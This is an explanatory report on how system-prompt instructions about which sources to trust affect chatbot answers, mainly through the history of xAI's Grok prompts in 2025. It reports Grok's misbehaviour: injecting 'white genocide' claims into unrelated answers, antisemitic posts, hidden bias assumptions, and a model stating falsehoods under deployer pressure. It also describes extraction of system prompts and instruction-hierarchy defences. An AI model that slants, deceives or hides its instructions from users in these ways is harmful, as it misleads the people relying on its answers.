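# How system prompt instructions about source trust change a model's factual and political answers

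## How an instruction about sources reaches the answer

A system prompt is standing text that a company places before a user's messages to direct how a language model answers. The company or developer that puts the model into a product and writes this text is the deployer, and users usually do not see what it has written. Much of it can be mundane. Microsoft's instructions for Sydney, a chatbot it released in 2023, asked for short answers, respect for the copyright in books and song lyrics, and a polite refusal of jokes that could hurt a group of people, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*

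Some system prompts contain source-trust instructions, lines that tell the model which kinds of source to believe, prefer, doubt or ignore. Others contain a licence to offend, a line that permits or encourages claims or a tone the model would otherwise avoid. Much of the public record on both comes from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (called SpaceXAI in 2026 reporting), because xAI published Grok's prompts. At times, these told the model to treat media viewpoints as biased and allowed it to make "politically incorrect" claims. Such lines can affect answers in roughly the same way in any chatbot that combines a system prompt with web search.

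### What the model receives

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the product places it in a much longer text and sends the whole text to the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes this input as a list of messages, each labeled by origin. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person typing, and tool messages from programs such as a search engine. The list also includes the model's own earlier replies. Both system and developer messages are system prompts in the ordinary sense, since both can hold standing text that the user did not write.

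Many products also insert user memory, which is stored notes about the person asking. These notes may sit in the system prompt or in a hidden message just before the question. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) found that a single sentence of user memory can change which sources a model cites.

Search adds material to the input as the model works. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models through a typical loop, in which the model writes a query, gets back up to ten results (each with a title, some text and a web address), and then either selects from them or searches again. The system prompt is in the input throughout, from the model's first query to the last sentence of its answer.

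### Why the system prompt carries special weight

All of this reaches the model as text, and a model trained only to predict how text continues has no particular reason to obey one passage over another. It learns which instructions take priority in post-training, the later stage that teaches it to follow instructions and gives it its usual manner and views. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes one way to do this. The researchers took pairs of system prompts and user requests and had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, rewrite half of the requests to conflict with the system prompt. To earn its reward, the model in training had to work out how the two texts related. The aim was for it to follow the system prompt and refuse the conflicting part of the request, while still helping with the rest.

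Developers rank instructions in broadly the same order but differ in the details. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) puts the system prompt above the user, the user above the conversation history, and all of them above tool output. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, likens the deployer to a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted manager or employer". Developers fix the labels for these ranks during training, and models learn fewer than five levels, according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026).

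Search results rank lowest in the order of authority, and OpenAI gives them no authority to instruct the model. If a web page contains a command, the model should treat the command as information about the page, but it can still base its answer on the page's figures. When a system prompt line at the top of the order disparages newspapers, a newspaper article that might refute the line enters at the bottom, as material for the model to weigh in light of that line.

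A deployer can change a prompt in minutes. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that correcting even one false belief by altering the model itself would be slow and technically difficult. Changing the prompt is unreliable, however. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech said in the same article that models can respond unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially when these conflict with other instructions from the platform or the user. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company's models do not yet fully behave as the document intends. The effect of a given instruction on the answers therefore has to be measured, because it can't be determined from the wording alone.

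### Four routes from the prompt to the answer

An instruction about which sources to trust can affect the answer before the model receives any documents, by changing what it searches for. A model told to prefer official figures may name a statistics agency in its query, and one told to distrust the press may look for eyewitness posts. The model may also search again if the first results come from less trusted sources. The answer cannot draw on documents the search missed, even if the model treats the ones it finds fairly.

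Once the results are in, the instruction can change which claims the model repeats as fact and which sources it cites. These sources may differ, since a model may cite a page in order to contradict it, or take a figure from a page it does not cite. The instruction acts alongside preferences that the model already has. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. They showed each pair first without sources, then with the two versions attributed to different kinds of source, and measured how far the probability of each answer moved. Overall, the models favoured government sources most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. Repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse this order.

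Some instructions shift such preferences more than others. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, had models choose among three articles, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, on each of 3,855 news events. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little, and at times it strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist ones. A specific criterion worked much better in a separate test with Amazon sellers, where GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer in 48.4 per cent of cases without guidance and in 70 per cent when told to put price first. The two tasks differ in more than the wording of the prompt, so the contrast is only suggestive. Song and colleagues weakened source preferences in shopping, hotel and paper searches, though not with news, by using a prompt aimed at the models' preconceptions about particular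 sources. An instruction that names a criterion seems likely to change a model's choices more than a general request for fairness.

Where the evidence is disputed, the prompt can also affect the position the model takes. By default, OpenAI wants its models to rely on evidence from reliable sources for factual questions, and to present the main views on moral questions without choosing between them. It lets deployers override these defaults. In one of its examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action. OpenAI marks "No", followed by an argument, as the correct reply and a neutral reply as a violation, and notes that the user may not know that the default has been changed. A source-trust instruction can have a similar but milder effect if it leads the model to disregard most of the sources on one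 side, because a live dispute will then look settled.

The last route is tone and character. OpenAI intends a model's tone to shift on a hint from the context, but its truthfulness and objectivity to change only on an explicit instruction. Under that design, permission to offend would make an answer ruder without changing its facts. In *Mecha-Hitler, Grok, and why it's so hard*, Sean Goedecke gives a reason to doubt that tone and facts separate so cleanly. He argues that the text a model learns from contains many characters, that post-training selects some of them, and that the system prompt narrows the selection to one. A character has many traits, so a deployer who asks for one may also get related ones, including opinions. The essay is commentary, and its remarks about what Grok's prompt contained are guesses, but experiments can test the general idea.

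### One question under different instructions

Suppose a user asks whether crime rose last year, and the search returns three items. The national statistics office reports 4 per cent fewer recorded offences than the year before, although shoplifting rose by 9 per cent. A newspaper leads with the office's shoplifting figure and quotes a shopkeepers' association on thefts not reported to the police. In a popular social media post, someone claims that crime has doubled and that the government is hiding it. The case and the answers are invented, and a real model might answer differently.

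With no instruction, the model would probably answer that recorded crime fell by 4 per cent, that shoplifting rose, and that some thefts never reach the police. It would cite the statistics office and the newspaper and leave out the post. This matches the order of trust that Schuster and colleagues found. Their result on repetition suggests that three posts making the same claim might be more likely to affect the answer than one.

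Now the deployer adds "assume media viewpoints are biased". The model is most likely to drop the newspaper, and with it the newspaper's one useful addition, the point about unreported thefts. It is hard to predict what the model will use instead, because the instruction doesn't define "media" or specify which sources to trust. One model might rely on the statistics office and give a narrower answer. Another might take the instruction as a reason to include opposing views, and report that many people believe crime is far worse than the official figures show. It might even discount the official shoplifting figure because a newspaper printed it.

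The instruction "Prefer official statistics" gives the model a criterion, so its effect is easier to predict. The answer opens with the 4 per cent fall, cites the statistics office, and may stop there. Whether this improves the answer depends on the question, because official counts are a good guide to crimes that police record but a poor guide to crimes that victims don't report. An instruction that excludes the social media post may also exclude the warning about what the count omits.

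Both lines leave the conclusion open. If the statistics office had reported a rise of 4 per cent, a model told to "prefer official statistics" would answer that crime rose. An instruction to reach a set conclusion, such as "say that crime is rising", produces the same answer whatever figures the model finds. Permission to make politically incorrect claims names neither a source nor a conclusion. A model with that permission might give the correct figures in a sneering tone, or it might add a remark about which ethnic group does the stealing, a claim that none of the three results supports.

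Real prompts can blur these categories. An instruction to distrust every source that reports a fall in crime is worded as a source-trust instruction, but in effect it sets the conclusion. Researchers can tell the two apart in a laboratory by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the search results, but they can seldom do this with a product on the market.

### Why one screenshot proves little

A model asked the same question twice will often give different answers. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software normally draws one at random. OpenAI describes the assistant's messages as "sampled from the language model". A different draw early in the answer leads to a different continuation, and in a system with search it can lead to a different query and so different evidence. Hagar treats a single run as one draw from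 a distribution, and repeats every combination of model, question and condition ten times.

A single answer is weak evidence that an instruction was present, even if the instruction has a large effect. Suppose the model cites the newspaper in 60 per cent of its answers to the crime question without any instruction, and in 40 per cent under "assume media viewpoints are biased". A screenshot of an answer that does not cite the newspaper then multiplies the odds that the instruction was present by only 1.5, because such answers appear 60 per cent of the time with the instruction and 40 per cent without it. A reader who began at even odds should now consider the instruction 60 per cent likely. Twenty answers under each condition would still be too few to distinguish the effect from chance, because the expected gap of 20 percentage points would be only about 1.3 times its standard error, the typical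 size of a chance difference. With a hundred answers under each condition, the ratio is about 2.9, and chance becomes a poor explanation.

A screenshot is stronger evidence when it shows something the model otherwise almost never does. In May 2025 Grok answered a question about a baseball player's statistics and then discussed attacks on white farmers in South Africa, and 404 Media reported that it was doing the same all afternoon. The change was clear without a significance test, but its cause was not clear from the answers, since a new system prompt and a faulty round of training can produce similar answers. People also share odd answers rather than dull ones, and a screenshot may leave out the earlier conversation, the user memory and the model version.

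### What each kind of evidence can establish

Published prompts show what a deployer told its model on a given date, if the text is complete and was in use. They do not show that the model followed the instructions. Researchers can connect wording to behaviour more easily for Grok than for other chatbots because xAI published so much, but a result on Grok also reflects Grok's own post-training and may not hold for other models. Incident reports show what a live system did, but usually leave the cause open unless the company gives its own explanation.

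Controlled experiments provide the best evidence on cause. A researcher who changes one line of the prompt and keeps the model, the questions and the search results the same can attribute the difference in the answers to that line. But these experiments are less realistic, and Hagar warns that findings from his test system may not carry over to commercial products. Audits of deployed systems record what users actually get, but they can rarely isolate the prompt's effect because the search engine and post-training also shape the answers. Detection tests measure how much an outsider can learn about the instructions from the answers alone. A success shows that an instruction has a detectable effect under the conditions of the test. A failure may mean that the deployer gave no such instruction, that the model ignored it, or that the tester asked the wrong questions.

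## What Grok's published prompts said and how they were revised

Since May 2025, xAI has kept some of Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site that stores files with a dated history of every change. Anyone can see which words the company added or removed. No such history exists for earlier prompts, so their wording comes from users who got the chatbot to show its instructions.

### February 2025: sources to ignore

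On 23 February 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, reported a new line in Grok 3's prompt: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." According to a post reprinted by Latin Times, the line was in the part of the prompt that handles search results. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the change. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made it without asking anyone for approval, and that xAI reversed it once users pointed it out.

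The line is a real example of a source-trust instruction that in effect sets the conclusion, because it excludes a newspaper or a university only if that source reports that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Read literally, "mention" also covers an article that repeats the accusation in order to rebut it. A user who asked Grok about misinformation on X would have received an answer based on the remaining sources.

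Babuschkin also wrote that xAI had a policy of leaving its system prompts unprotected so that users could see what the company was asking Grok to do. This made the February line easy to find, but users who wanted to check the prompt had to extract it themselves and had no official earlier version to compare it with.

### May 2025: the first published prompts

In mid-May someone changed Grok's prompt again, without authorisation according to xAI, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company responded by publishing its prompts on GitHub and promising to keep doing so, The Verge reported in *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) tested whether outsiders can detect political steering, and noted that they could not include the prompt behind the incident because xAI had never released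 it.

The 16 May release included separate instructions for four products: the Grok 3 chat assistant, a research function called DeepSearch, the "Grok Explain" feature on X, and the bot that replies to posts on X. In them, xAI told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical". *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) paraphrases a further warning to Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

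The May text applies broadly, since "mainstream authority" could cover a statistics office or a medical association as easily as a newspaper. But the instruction is mild. A model that checks a newspaper's claim, finds it sound and repeats it has complied, because the warning does not state that such sources are wrong or that their opponents are right. This scepticism could even improve an answer if the model applied it evenly, but a model might not do so, because the warning directs suspicion only at mainstream sources.

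### July 2025: biased viewpoints and "politically incorrect" claims

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". xAI added several lines to the published prompts at 7:01pm Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, according to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. Quiroz-Gutierrez dates the change to Monday, citing Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI. Both dates may be right, because the GitHub timestamp records when xAI posted the text, not when Grok started using it. The Verge also said that xAI might have made other changes that it did not publish.

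One of the new lines applied to any query that needed analysis of "current events, subjective claims, or statistics". For these queries, xAI told Grok to search for diverse sources representing all parties and to "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", adding that there was "No need to repeat this to the user." In another line, xAI told Grok that its answers "should not shy away" from politically incorrect claims, provided these were "well substantiated".

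The first of these covers only subjective viewpoints, though people often shorten it to "the media is biased". Suppose a newspaper reports that recorded crime fell by 4 per cent and adds that ministers have grown complacent. Only the remark about ministers is a subjective viewpoint, so a model that followed the wording exactly would treat the figure like any other figure. The distinction is hard to apply because reporting mixes facts with viewpoints. Calling the fall "modest" is a judgement, and so is choosing to lead with shoplifting when the total is down.

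A biased opinion is not necessarily false. A model could follow the instruction by attributing an opinion to the newspaper that holds it, by setting a contrary opinion beside it, or by leaving it out. The first two fit the prompt better because the same sentence asks for sources from all parties, but the text doesn't rule out the third. If the model also follows the request not to repeat the assumption to the user, a reader who notices that a newspaper's view is missing has no way of knowing that the model presumed it was biased.

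The July line is narrower than the May one because it applies only to the media and no longer to authority in general. It is also stronger. In May xAI asked the model not to trust such sources automatically but left it to judge them, whereas in July xAI made that judgment for the model before it had read anything.

The second line permits the model to make claims that may offend, provided they are "well substantiated". If the model applied this condition strictly, the line would affect only claims that have good evidence behind them but that post-training has taught the model to avoid or soften. Such claims exist, but there are probably few of them. However, xAI gave no standard for "well substantiated" and left the model to judge, under a prompt that had just lowered the standing of press opinion but not that of posts on X. The phrase "should not shy away" also goes beyond permission, since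 it treats avoidance as the fault to correct.

On the night of Tuesday 8 July, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks on X, xAI deleted the line permitting "politically incorrect" claims, which had been in the prompt for about two days. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported the deletion, citing The Verge.

### The line returns, with additions

xAI soon brought the line back. When The Decoder covered the company's apology for the posts, it quoted a revised prompt in which politically incorrect claims had to be "well substantiated with empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". This is a tighter condition. Under the earlier wording, a handful of vivid stories might have passed as substantiation, and the revision excludes them.

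xAI had also changed the line on sources. Grok was now to assume that subjective viewpoints from "media and X users" were biased. On paper, this removes the imbalance in the version of 6 July, which cast doubt on a columnist's opinion but not on the same opinion in a popular post. The trigger is different as well. The new line applies to "a controversial query that requires web or X search", so a routine question about statistics no longer sets it off. But the model has to decide what counts as controversial, and it may decide before it has seen any results.

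On 15 July xAI announced further edits and explained them. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded the explanation and the new text. xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web because it has none, and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI also said that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought about a topic, it reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and looked up what Musk or xAI might have said.

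To address the second problem, xAI told Grok to base its responses on its own "independent analysis" and not on views that Musk, the company or earlier versions of Grok had expressed. This is also a source-trust instruction, and the only one in the published record that tells the model not to rely on the views of the company or its owner. It doesn't specify what evidence "independent analysis" should use, so the model's answer will depend on its training and the rest of the prompt, including any instructions about the media.

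To address the surname problem, xAI added a line to Grok 4's prompt. For questions about Grok's own "identity, behavior, or preferences", the line stated that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" and that Grok should avoid searching. xAI later added "even when asked" to the instruction against searching.

No other published line is so absolute about sources. The 6 July line has the model presume bias in one kind of statement, whereas this one has it distrust every outside source on its subject. That subject is narrow, but it extends beyond surnames to Grok's behaviour, including whether it posted antisemitic remarks in July. Press reports and the posts themselves are the obvious evidence on that question, but under a literal reading the model should neither trust them nor look for them. xAI's explanation does not suggest that it intended this, and a model might well answer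 sensibly anyway.

### The Grok 4 prompt as a whole

Kröger and Barkett print the complete Grok 4 prompt in their appendix. Much of it covers routine product matters. xAI lists the apps that offer Grok, explains which subscription includes which model, and tells Grok to refer users with questions about prices to a web page and to ask before generating an image.

Ten general guidelines follow. In three of them, xAI instructs Grok to distrust or reject third-party sources about itself, its own earlier "inappropriate or vulgar" output when it appears in search results, and subjective viewpoints from the media. Another encourages "deeper and wider searches" of X. If a user tries to force a partisan answer or a set format on a subjective political question, Grok may ignore the user and look for a non-partisan view instead. Under the last guideline, Grok should not mention the guidelines unless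 the user explicitly asks for them.

This text includes the words "even when asked", so it dates from after the first mid-July edits. It lists only the media, not X users, as a source of biased viewpoints. It allows politically incorrect claims that are "well substantiated" but doesn't mention empirical evidence, and it omits the line about independent analysis. Someone who arranged all the quoted prompts by date would conclude that xAI had introduced three safeguards and dropped them within weeks.

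A more likely explanation is that the quotations come from different files. Willison notes that xAI made the two mid-July changes in separate files, and that only the line on identity went into the Grok 4 file. The version with "media and X users" also included an instruction not to engage with people trying to manipulate or provoke Grok, which suits a bot that replies in public better than a chat app. If so, Grok on X and Grok in the app had different instructions in the same week about how to treat the same post, and identifying a Grok system prompt from July 2025 would require the file name as well as the date.

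This matters for replay tests, in which researchers ask one model the same questions under successive historical prompts. The New York Times ran such a test with prompts that included those of 16 May and 6 July, according to The Decoder. These tests can show how a prompt affects the model's answers, but to learn what users saw, researchers also need to know which product used that prompt.

### The record for 2026

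In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed the contents of xAI's GitHub repository of prompt files. It held prompts for Grok 4 on its website and on X, for Grok 3, for the Explain feature and for the bot, along with text that xAI inserts ahead of requests made through its API, the interface that developers use. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which drew on evidence up to 3 June 2026, gave the same list and dated the last update to December 2025. The institute still wrote that xAI "regularly releases" its prompts, which is hard to reconcile with that date.

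xAI kept releasing Grok models after it last updated the repository. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April, about four months after that update. In August the company released Grok 4.6 under the SpaceXAI name, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The dated inventories end before that release, so they cannot show whether the company resumed publishing prompts with it. They do show that Grok 4.20 was in use for two months with no new prompt in the repository.

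Judging from the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI's safety documents do not fill the gap either. xAI states there that it tested the model "with our production system prompt" but does not print the prompt, so readers cannot tell from the card whether an instruction about sources influenced the reported dishonesty and sycophancy scores.

Collections of prompts that outsiders have extracted from commercial chatbots are a partial substitute for the repository. One of them, *System Prompts Leaks*, includes text for "Grok 4.2" with several personalities. Such text may be accurate, but the repository was more useful because xAI confirmed that the text was its own and provided a dated history of edits.

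The other is Grok Build, a programming tool whose code SpaceXAI released in July 2026 after a privacy dispute. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build* (2026) reports that the code includes the tool's prompts. The main prompt doesn't demand secrecy, but the prompts for its subagents, helper models that take on parts of a task, forbid them to reveal their instructions to the user. This is a real disclosure, but a coding tool's prompts reveal little about how the consumer chatbot treats newspapers as sources.

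By April 2026, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major lab that published the system prompts of its chat products. The official record up to June 2026 does not show whether Grok 4.20 still received the line on media viewpoints. Claims about Grok's instructions that are based on the repository apply only to 2025.

### Published text and deployed text

Even for 2025, the repository does not contain all the instructions Grok received. On 12 July xAI published an analysis of the antisemitic posts, which Willison (2025) reproduced in part. The company said it had run ablations, removing or changing parts of the instructions to see which caused the behaviour, and it blamed three lines. In one, xAI had described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In the others, it had told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human".

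The first of these resembles the published line on politically incorrect claims, but it is about people rather than claims, and it sets no conditions, whereas the published line requires evidence. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the blamed line also appears in no version of the prompts xAI had published. If xAI's account is correct, anyone who relied on the repository to explain the events of 8 July would not have found the line responsible.

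By that account, the lines reached the bot because an update to upstream code had put old instructions back into use for 16 hours. This suggests that a published prompt can differ from what the model receives in two ways. First, staff may forget to copy a new version to the repository. Willison described this process as manual and urged xAI to make the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Second, other code may add text to the prompt before it reaches the model, even when the published file is current. Copying the file automatically would not reveal that text, so xAI would have to publish the finished prompt that the model receives.

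The table sets out the main wordings of 2025 and where each one is on record.

| Date in 2025 | Wording | Where the text is on record |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Ignore sources that say Musk or Trump spread misinformation | Users' posts on X, confirmed by xAI |
| Mid-May | The change behind the "white genocide" replies | Never released |
| 16 May | "Extremely skeptical"; no automatic deference to mainstream authority or media | GitHub |
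| 6 July | Subjective media viewpoints are biased; politically incorrect claims allowed if "well substantiated" | GitHub; xAI deleted the second line on 8 July |
| Early July | "Not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" | xAI's statement of 12 July only |
| After 8 July | Viewpoints from "media and X users" are biased; politically incorrect claims need empirical evidence | Revised prompt quoted in the press |
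| Mid-July | Independent analysis; no trust in third-party sources about Grok | GitHub |

The published history omits the February, mid-May and early-July wordings, which are the ones xAI itself disowned or blamed for an incident. The repository did not exist in February. The other two omissions are more troubling, because xAI responded to the May incident by promising to publish its prompts, and that promise was nearly two months old by the July incident. The published prompts are therefore a poor sample of the instructions that did visible damage, but they are better evidence of the wording xAI was prepared to defend in public and keep.

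The files are also limited because they are templates, written in a language called Jinja2, that the product fills in each time someone uses it. In a Chinese copy of the May release, Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版*, a line telling Grok that it can search the web and X appears only if a setting called "disable_search" is off, and a passage about remembering earlier conversations appears only if "enable_memory" is on. One file can therefore produce several prompts, and the repository does not show which settings applied to a given user on a given day.

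The search setting matters most for source-trust instructions. The later line on media viewpoints applies to controversial queries that need a search, so it has little effect when search is off, even if it is still in the prompt. xAI also inserts its own text ahead of some API requests, so a researcher who sends Grok a historical prompt through the API may be testing that prompt together with xAI's added text.

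Asking a chatbot for its prompt is an imperfect way to check which prompt it is using. In July 2025 a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, then available on a $300-a-month plan, to show its prompt, and it refused. This looked like a retreat from the openness Babuschkin had professed in a February post, which he had deleted by then. Willison, who reported the case, later added two less damning possibilities. The interface may have failed to display the tags in the prompt, in which case the refusal was a fault rather than a policy. And where Heavy did appear to show its instructions, it may have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search and repeated that. A model with search can repeat any published prompt this way, whether or not that prompt is in use.

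Most of these limits would apply to any deployer that publishes its prompts by hand, from templates, for a product with several layers of code. Grok differs in that xAI's own statements reveal the gap between the published prompts and the live product, though they also support part of the record. On 15 July the company described two faults in the live product and pointed to the GitHub edits meant to correct them, which is good evidence that those lines were in use. The evidence for the 6 July lines is weaker. They were certainly published and probably deployed, but the best evidence that they reached users is that Grok's answers changed at about the same time.

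## Source instructions in other products and the rules on disclosing them

Deployers other than xAI also tell their models which sources to believe. Some direct their models to official records, some to their own political allies, and others to sources the user already trusts. These instructions may be public, leaked, or built into the software without any written text.

### What Anthropic tells Claude about sources

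Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude chat products since August 2024, when it promised to keep them up to date, as Willison noted in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024). These prompts apply to the website and mobile apps but not the API, according to Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026).

The most detailed instructions about sources come from a prompt that Anthropic did not release. Adversa AI's *Original Claude System Prompt* (2026) reproduces this prompt, which is for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and dated 6 February 2026. Under this prompt, Claude should "Favor original sources", such as company blogs, peer-reviewed papers and government sites, over aggregators and other secondary sources. It should skip forums unless they are specifically relevant, ignore sources that promote hatred, and stay as politically neutral as possible when it refers to web content. When results conflict,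 it should search again.

The prompt also instructs Claude to generally believe search results, even surprising ones such as the sudden death of a public figure. Claude should be sceptical about subjects that attract conspiracy theories, including "contested political events", and those where sellers compete to rank highly, such as product recommendations. xAI's July 2025 line told Grok to presume that one class of publisher was biased. Anthropic's wording bases doubt on the subject instead, but Claude must still decide which political events are contested and which results about them to doubt.

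A preference for original sources doesn't favour any political party, but it can favour whoever has a stake in the answer. For example, a company's blog is the original source on the safety of its own product, while a newspaper investigation that contradicts the blog is a secondary source. On the invented crime question, this preference would work much like "prefer official statistics".

There is good reason to think the extracted text is broadly authentic. In May 2025, Willison compared Anthropic's published Claude 4 prompt with a leaked copy and counted 6,471 tokens of search instructions that Anthropic had left out. In September 2026, he asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from its published prompt, and it replied that some of its instructions, including its web search and citation guidelines, arrive in separate unpublished blocks (*Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want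 to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026). A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but here it agrees with the leaked text. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian-language page with the June prompt in English, contains no instruction to prefer original sources. Anthropic publishes far more than most of its rivals but omits the instructions that govern search.

The source-trust instructions Anthropic publishes tend to be narrow and to name the source. In its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Claude declines to give dosing protocols for illegal drugs and can refer the user to three harm-reduction websites. Willison found no web address outside Anthropic's own sites in any earlier Claude prompt on record. By 30 October, Anthropic had added a rule on children's medicines to the prompt for Claude Opus 5, reproduced in its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus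 5* (2026). Claude must treat the product label as the most reliable source and confirm it against an official copy, such as the one on DailyMed, a US government database. If Claude can't find the label, it must not give a dose from memory.

The Opus 5 prompt also includes a short account of how Anthropic suspended two of its models in June 2026 to comply with US export controls. It contains instructions to refer users to Anthropic's own statement for more and to look for newer information when Claude can search. When Claude can't search, a user who asks about a dispute between Anthropic and the government gets an answer based only on Anthropic's account. xAI's instruction not to trust third-party sources about Grok went further, because it also discouraged searching.

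### How Claude handles contested politics

Anthropic's instructions on politics concern balance more than sources. In 2024, Anthropic wanted Claude to help people express views it disagreed with and then discuss the broader perspective, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior*. The 2026 prompts keep this idea, and under them Claude should present a position as its defenders would, be cautious about giving its own opinion on ongoing disputes, and end persuasive writing with opposing perspectives or empirical disputes, "even for positions it agrees with".

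The Opus 5 prompt of 30 October 2026, four days before the US midterm elections, had specific rules on candidates, which the June prompt for Fable 5 lacked. Under these rules, when a user asks who a politician is or where a party stands, Claude describes what they have said and done and doesn't volunteer arguments for or against them. When a user asks for a critique, Claude gives it in full, then summarizes the best opposing arguments in a few sentences. It states settled facts plainly and adds no verdict on what is "genuinely contested".

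On 9 November Anthropic added a passage about helping people decide how to vote. Claude should ask for their priorities and "the voices they trust", and then note what positions those groups and writers have taken on each race. This source-trust instruction respects users' judgement about whom to believe by letting them choose the sources. However, a person who trusts a party newspaper will get that newspaper's views, and two neighbours who ask the same question may get answers built on different sources. Claude may name a candidate who fits the person's stated views, but not a party, and it must not infer a vote from personal characteristics.

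Anthropic says in its election safeguards update that it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints alike and then adds neutrality instructions to every conversation on Claude.ai. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* interprets the policy as an accommodation to current political demands in the US, and cites answers that may mention respect for traditional values and institutions. The 2024 wording predates the federal order on "woke AI" by about a year, so political pressure can't explain where the policy came from, though it may well explain some of the emphasis.

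### ChatGPT, Gemini and search assistants

Neither OpenAI nor Google publishes the prompts of its chat products, so much less can be reported about these main rivals of Anthropic. OpenAI's Model Spec states how its models should treat evidence by default, but not what ChatGPT's prompt adds. Outsiders have extracted prompts for ChatGPT, Gemini and various search assistants, but cannot check them against a published version.

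In August 2025 Willison described an undocumented prompt that OpenAI appeared to insert before developers' own instructions when they used GPT-5 through the API. The lines he quoted dealt with the length and detail of answers, not sources, but they complicate experiments in the same way as the text xAI adds to some API requests.

A search assistant can also restrict its sources without a written instruction. The AI search company Perplexity lets developers limit API searches to a list of websites or exclude particular ones. The model never receives the excluded pages, so even the complete prompt would not reveal the exclusion.

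### Products with a declared side or character

Truth Social, the social network owned by Donald Trump's media company, launched a search tool built on Perplexity's technology in August 2025. When Axios tested the tool, it drew mostly on conservative outlets, above all Fox News, while Perplexity's public version drew on a wider range. The tool's sources were probably restricted, since a website filter would produce this pattern and Perplexity said its customers can select sources. However, this restriction is not documented, because the test showed the tool's results but not its settings.

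Gab, a social network popular with the far right, took a cruder approach with its chatbot Arya. In 2024 users got Arya to repeat its system prompt, which described Arya as unbiased and then listed its beliefs, including that the 2020 US election was rigged, that climate change is a scam, and that the accepted account of the Holocaust is exaggerated. These instructions set the chatbot's conclusions directly, without addressing which sources to trust.

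A deployer who wants a partisan chatbot may be able to get one by writing a system prompt instead of training a model, though models differ in how readily they obey such a prompt. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and that in some circumstances it more readily states known falsehoods when a deployer wants it to.

Besides its main prompt, Grok has had prompts for partisan or eccentric characters. In August 2025 404 Media reported that Grok's website had exposed the prompts for several personas, among them a "crazy conspiracist". In that prompt, xAI wrote that the character spends much of its time on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and watches videos from Infowars, a conspiracy-theory outlet. This biography also works as an instruction about which sources to imitate. A user who picks a conspiracy theorist from a menu knows roughly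 what to expect, unlike someone who sees only a screenshot of the answer.

### Two corrections from 2024

In August 2024 five US secretaries of state, the officials who run elections in many states, complained to Musk that Grok had given voters false information about ballot deadlines. X then made Grok show a notice directing users with election questions to Vote.gov, a government site. The notice could have come from the system prompt or from the app's code. Either way, it was about as defensible as an instruction on sources can be, because the subject was narrow, the right answers were on official record, and users could see where they were being sent.

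That February, Google had suspended Gemini's pictures of people after the tool drew people of varied ethnicity when users asked for German soldiers of the Second World War and for America's founders. Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan explained that the company had tuned the tool to show a range of people and had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Showing a range was reasonable for a request such as "a doctor", but not for one with a historical answer. Users also extracted text suggesting that the product added ethnic terms to their requests, but Google's explanation did not say whether the fault lay in a prompt, in training or in both.

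### Where guidance becomes distortion

Every product with search has to rank sources somehow. If the deployer gives no guidance, the ranking depends on the model's training and the search engine. The dispute is over which kinds of guidance are acceptable. Guidance can be judged on even-handedness, disclosure or accuracy, and judgments of the same products differ depending on which standard is used.

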